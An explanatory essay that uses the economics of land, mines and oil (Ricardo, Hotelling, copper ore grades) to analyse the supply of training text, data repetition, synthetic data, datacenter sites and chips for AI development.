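In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same outlay (a quarter was eight bushels). Settlers farm the best land first and turn to worse land as the population grows. Once they farm the third grade, the price of corn must cover the cost of growing it there, so the owner of the best land can charge a rent of 20 quarters.

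A farmer can also spend more on land already in use. In Ricardo's example, the first £1,000 yields 100 quarters of grain, the second 85 and the third 75. The marginal return is then 75 quarters, while the average is about 87. Ricardo applied the same reasoning to mines. The poorest mine in use sets the value of the metal, which rises as miners dig deeper and falls when they get better tools or find richer mines.

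In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling asked how quickly the owner of a finite stock would sell it. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $40 more than it costs to extract, and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner who sells now will have $42 in a year. If owners expect to make more than $42 by waiting, they hold back oil, which raises today's price. If they expect less, they sell now, which lowers it. The market settles when the net price $p$, the price less the extraction cost, is expected to grow at the interest rate $r$:

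$$p_t = p_0(1+r)^t$$

Real prices have rarely followed this rule. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviewed studies of 11 metals and fuels from 1870 to 1990 and found that none had clearly rising prices throughout. Better technology and unexpected discoveries can hide growing scarcity for a long time. Livernois simulated 100 periods in which the rule held but costs fell and owners occasionally found new reserves. Prices eventually rose, but the first 50 or 60 periods showed almost no sign of the rule.

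Explorers also tend to find large deposits early. Livernois notes that this would probably happen even if they searched at random, because more deposits are undiscovered at the start. A curve of total oil found against wells drilled therefore tends to rise steeply and then flatten.

### Copper's falling ore grade

Copper shows how far technology can offset depletion. According to *Co-Dependencies in Copper*, yearly output rose from about half a million tonnes to over 15 million during the twentieth century, while the copper content of the ore fell from over 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. A tonne of copper takes at least 50 tonnes of ore at 2 percent and 200 at 0.5 percent. By the paper's estimate, the ore needed each year rose from around 10 million tonnes to over 5 billion, so producing 30 times as much copper took about 500 times as much ore.

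As ore grades fell, the energy needed to mine and process the ore for each tonne of copper would have roughly quadrupled if technology had not improved. Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, modeled the methods of the 1930s, 1970s and 2010s and concluded that better technology had so far offset the poorer ore. They also note that grades fell partly because new methods and higher demand led companies to mine different kinds of deposit, so a falling grade does not directly measure scarcity. The rising cost of frontier training runs should be interpreted with similar care, since developers can afford larger runs partly because compute has become cheaper.

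Philibert and Arndt write in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (2025) that known copper reserves have kept growing despite continued mining. They worry more about whether companies will open mines quickly enough. The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* reports a projection that mine output will peak at about 24 million tonnes around 2028 and fall below 19 million by 2035.

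Whether copper has become scarcer also depends on the measure. Livernois cites a study that found copper's price fell from 1870 to 2000 after a standard adjustment for inflation, but rose after the researchers corrected that adjustment for overstating inflation.

### Data as fossil fuel

Sutskever made his comparison in the December 2024 talk in which he said that pretraining as we know it would end. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that compute was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. The Decoder objected that people can copy data files but not oil, though it said he probably meant the limited knowledge that models can extract from the data. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research.

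Bengio and colleagues describe the OECD's 2030 scenarios for AI as a whole. In one, progress slows as antibiotic discovery did after the 1960s, when researchers had run out of easy finds from existing methods. In a faster scenario, AI resembles DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 because new methods replaced old ones.

Estimates of the stock of text differ widely. Bengio and colleagues put high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and say that training sets were approaching that limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, allowing for some repeated use, about 300 trillion tokens of public text were usable, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it in training sometime between 2026 and 2032.

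Part of the gap comes from what counts as usable text. Estimates of mining reserves have the same difficulty, because they include only what is worth extracting with current technology and at current prices. The low estimate of compute for Microsoft's latest base model implies training on about 60 trillion tokens. Either much of that text was repeated, synthetic or lower-quality, or the limit of 10 trillion tokens of usable text is too low.

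The 2022 scaling law gives a rough date. Tokens should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. Training runs would then grow from 60 trillion tokens in late 2026 to 300 trillion near the end of 2028. Better or private text could postpone that date, while restrictions on access could bring it forward. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* cites a finding that website owners closed 25 percent of high-quality sources to AI companies between 2023 and 2024.

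Oil forecasts give some reason to distrust such dates. In 1987 the US Geological Survey estimated at most a 5 percent chance that 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be discovered and developed. Livernois calculated that the world had produced 478 billion barrels since 1988 and still had over a trillion barrels of proven reserves. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell steeply two years after Sutskever's "peak data" remark. This is evidence against a literal reading of the remark, although OpenAI has not said how much text those models used or where it came from.

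### Reading the same text again

A developer short of text can train on the same text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth, which Lyu (2026) sets out in lecture slides. If a developer has $U$ tokens of distinct text and makes $K$ passes over them, the result is about as good as training once on

$$D = U\left[1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R}\right)\right]$$

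tokens of new text, where the fitted constant $R$ is about 15.4.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent in new text (multiples of the stock) | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

Pretraining most resembles mining in its use of text. The text remains after each pass, but that model has less left to learn from it. Copper is better suited to reuse. Philibert and Arndt say that about a third of the copper used in 2023 was recycled, and recycled copper performs as well as new.

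Training on 15 trillion tokens for four passes instead of one would cut the data term of the published 2022 formula from about 0.08 to about 0.06. No number of passes would cut it below 0.04.

Later work suggests that no single curve fits every dataset. Yan (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found that the number of passes that work almost as well as new text depends on the dataset's size and makeup. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text instead of learning general patterns. Past some point, another pass makes the model worse, and the compute is better used on a larger model. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that discourages large parameter values, cut this penalty by about 70 percent. The experiments used models of at most a billion parameters, so they are weak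 evidence about how many passes a frontier model can use.

The best number of passes also depends on the price of text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) derives a rule that matches the 2022 split when text is free and favors smaller collections and more passes as text gets more expensive.

Repeating data can work much better after pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned from worked examples of long reasoning. With the same total number of examples processed, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests. At that stage, a model can therefore learn a lot from a small supply of good examples, though it builds on knowledge already gained from a great deal of text.

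### Synthetic data and other substitutes

In economics, a backstop technology is a costlier substitute for a scarce resource. Its cost limits how high the resource's price can go. Synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, could limit the price of human text in the same way. The developer's cost is the compute needed to generate it.

The evidence on model-generated training data is best where a program can check the output. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have trained reasoning models on millions of model-generated chains of reasoning with verifiable steps. The check adds information that the first model didn't have, namely which of its attempts were right.

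Without a check, errors can build up. A model that slightly underestimates how often rare phrases occur will write text with too few of them, and a model trained on that text will produce fewer still. After several generations, the text may lose much of its variety, which researchers call model collapse. Bengio and colleagues see this risk in creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses. Some researchers hope to train separate models to check such work, but this remains largely theoretical. Collapse is most severe when synthetic text replaces human text, so developers can reduce the risk by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it.

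Video is another substitute, with perhaps $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ tokens available. A single frame contains less meaning than a paragraph, so video resembles a huge deposit of low-grade ore. Whether it helps will depend on better ways to extract useful information.

### Power sites, research ideas and chips

The comparison fits AI's other inputs to very different degrees.

| Input | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Do the best come first? | Does the next unit cost more? |
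|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Sites with cheap power | Yes, while occupied | Yes | Usually |
| Research ideas | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Chips | Yes, until they wear out or become obsolete | No, later ones are better | Not per FLOP, except in a shortage |

Datacenter sites fit Ricardo's account of land. Developers take the places with cheap and available power first, and the owners of those places can charge more when later arrivals have to accept worse ones. A site also remains usable afterwards, as farmland does. But differences in the price of power are small relative to what a chip earns. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5, the chip would cost 7 cents more per hour to run, about 3 percent of the $2.40 it rented for in April 2026. A six-month wait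 for a connection would usually cost more, so the most valuable sites are those that can get power soonest.

Research ideas fit the comparison with oil fields less well. The Transformer, which produced most of the measured efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, looks like a large early discovery, but reasoning models arrived seven years later. Oil discoveries in a basin taper off because the basin has a fixed size, whereas nobody knows how many useful ideas remain or whether more compute will bring others within reach. Ideas can also get harder to find without progress slowing, as happened in chip research.

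Chips are the least like a natural resource. Ricardo mocked the idea that rent benefits society. If it did, he said, people should want each year's machines to be less efficient than the last, because owners of older machines could then charge rent. New chips are normally better than old ones, which lowers the value of the old ones. The rise in H100 rents in 2026 was an exception caused by a shortage. New chip factories take three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues. A shortage can therefore last for years, but manufacturers can eventually end it.

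Hotelling had also written about depreciation, in 1925. Missemer (2022) used archival material to show that Hotelling considered this work closely connected to his theory of exhaustible resources. Depreciation suits chips better than exhaustion does, because an idle chip still uses up its useful life, while oil left in the ground remains there the next year.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike burning oil, training on text doesn't use it up, and this is the largest difference between the two. Ten developers can train on the same book, and each can train a new model on it next year. Hotelling's argument for holding back a resource therefore doesn't apply to text. A publisher that licenses its archive to one developer can still license it to another, so it gains nothing by waiting unless the license is exclusive or it expects the sale to weaken its bargaining position.

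An oil company usually keeps the field it discovers, but an AI company's idea can also help other companies once it leaks or a rival publishes something similar. Those companies get the method without paying for the failed experiments that led to it, so the return to the company that made the discovery may be smaller than the return to the industry.

Oil and AI also differ in how their costs change over time. A barrel of oil is much the same product as it was in 1950, and its cost tends to rise as the easy fields run out. The closest equivalent in AI is a fixed level of capability, which gets much cheaper every year. Costs rise only for capabilities that no model had before. A developer therefore usually loses money by holding back a finished model, while an owner of oil may gain by waiting to sell.

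Better models can also help find the next improvement by writing code, running experiments or checking synthetic data. Mining has had some feedback of this kind. Early steam engines burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, which let miners dig deeper and get more coal. But the engines used up the coal they burned, while a model can do research without losing any of its ability. How much this feedback speeds up AI research is still unclear.

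### Where it holds up better

Each step in AI capability is expensive even though data can be copied. If training costs have kept to their trend, each year's gain of about 14 points on Epoch AI's capability index has cost 3.5 times as much as the previous year's. Each year, algorithms have improved threefold and chips have provided 49 percent more compute per dollar. Without these improvements, the cost would have grown nearly 16-fold a year.

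Livernois cites an estimate that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen 22 percent a year without new technology, but rose only 2.7 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up, technology offset about 87 percent of the rise for gas and about 54 percent for frontier training. AI technology improves far faster than gas technology did, but the underlying cost of the next step in AI grows even faster. The comparison is rough because a point on the index, unlike a cubic meter of gas, has no fixed practical meaning.

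Companies in both industries also commit money before they know what it will yield. IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* says new mining projects need more capital as ore quality declines. It estimates that new mines for critical minerals will need about $500 billion by 2040 under current policies. The four big cloud companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone.

Scaling laws give AI companies one advantage over oil explorers by letting them use small runs to predict the loss (prediction error) of a large one fairly well, but the laws don't predict sales. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 improved as the scaling laws suggested, yet OpenAI discontinued it. An oil company that finds as much oil as its geologists predicted seldom has to abandon the well within months.

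Both industries have to reinvest just to maintain their output. An oil field past its peak commonly loses several percent of its output a year. The price of a fixed AI capability has recently fallen by 47 percent a quarter. If a developer's models earn $1 billion in one quarter and their earnings fall at that rate, new models must earn $470 million in the next quarter to keep the total level. Growth in use slows the actual decline, but it is probably still much faster than an oil field's.

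An oil field's output falls because of geology, while a model's earnings fall mainly because better and cheaper models replace it. If the oil industry stopped drilling, it would soon produce less oil, but if every developer stopped training, existing models could do as much work as before, and their owners might earn more from them for a while.

### Railways and fiber

Railways and telecom fiber are better comparisons for the risk of building too much. British investors lost heavily when the railway boom of the 1840s collapsed, but trains ran on many of the lines for generations. American telecom companies laid far more optical fiber in the late 1990s than their customers needed. Better equipment then let each strand carry far more data, which added to the surplus. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and other companies later used the cheap capacity.

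Datacenters could follow a similar course if AI companies build ahead of demand while new chips and algorithms multiply the work each site can do. Customers could then benefit even if the investors who paid for the sites did not. But railways and fiber remained useful for decades, so their second owners could wait for demand to grow. The buyer of a failed datacenter would get a building and a power connection that might last as long, but the chips could be obsolete before customers arrived.
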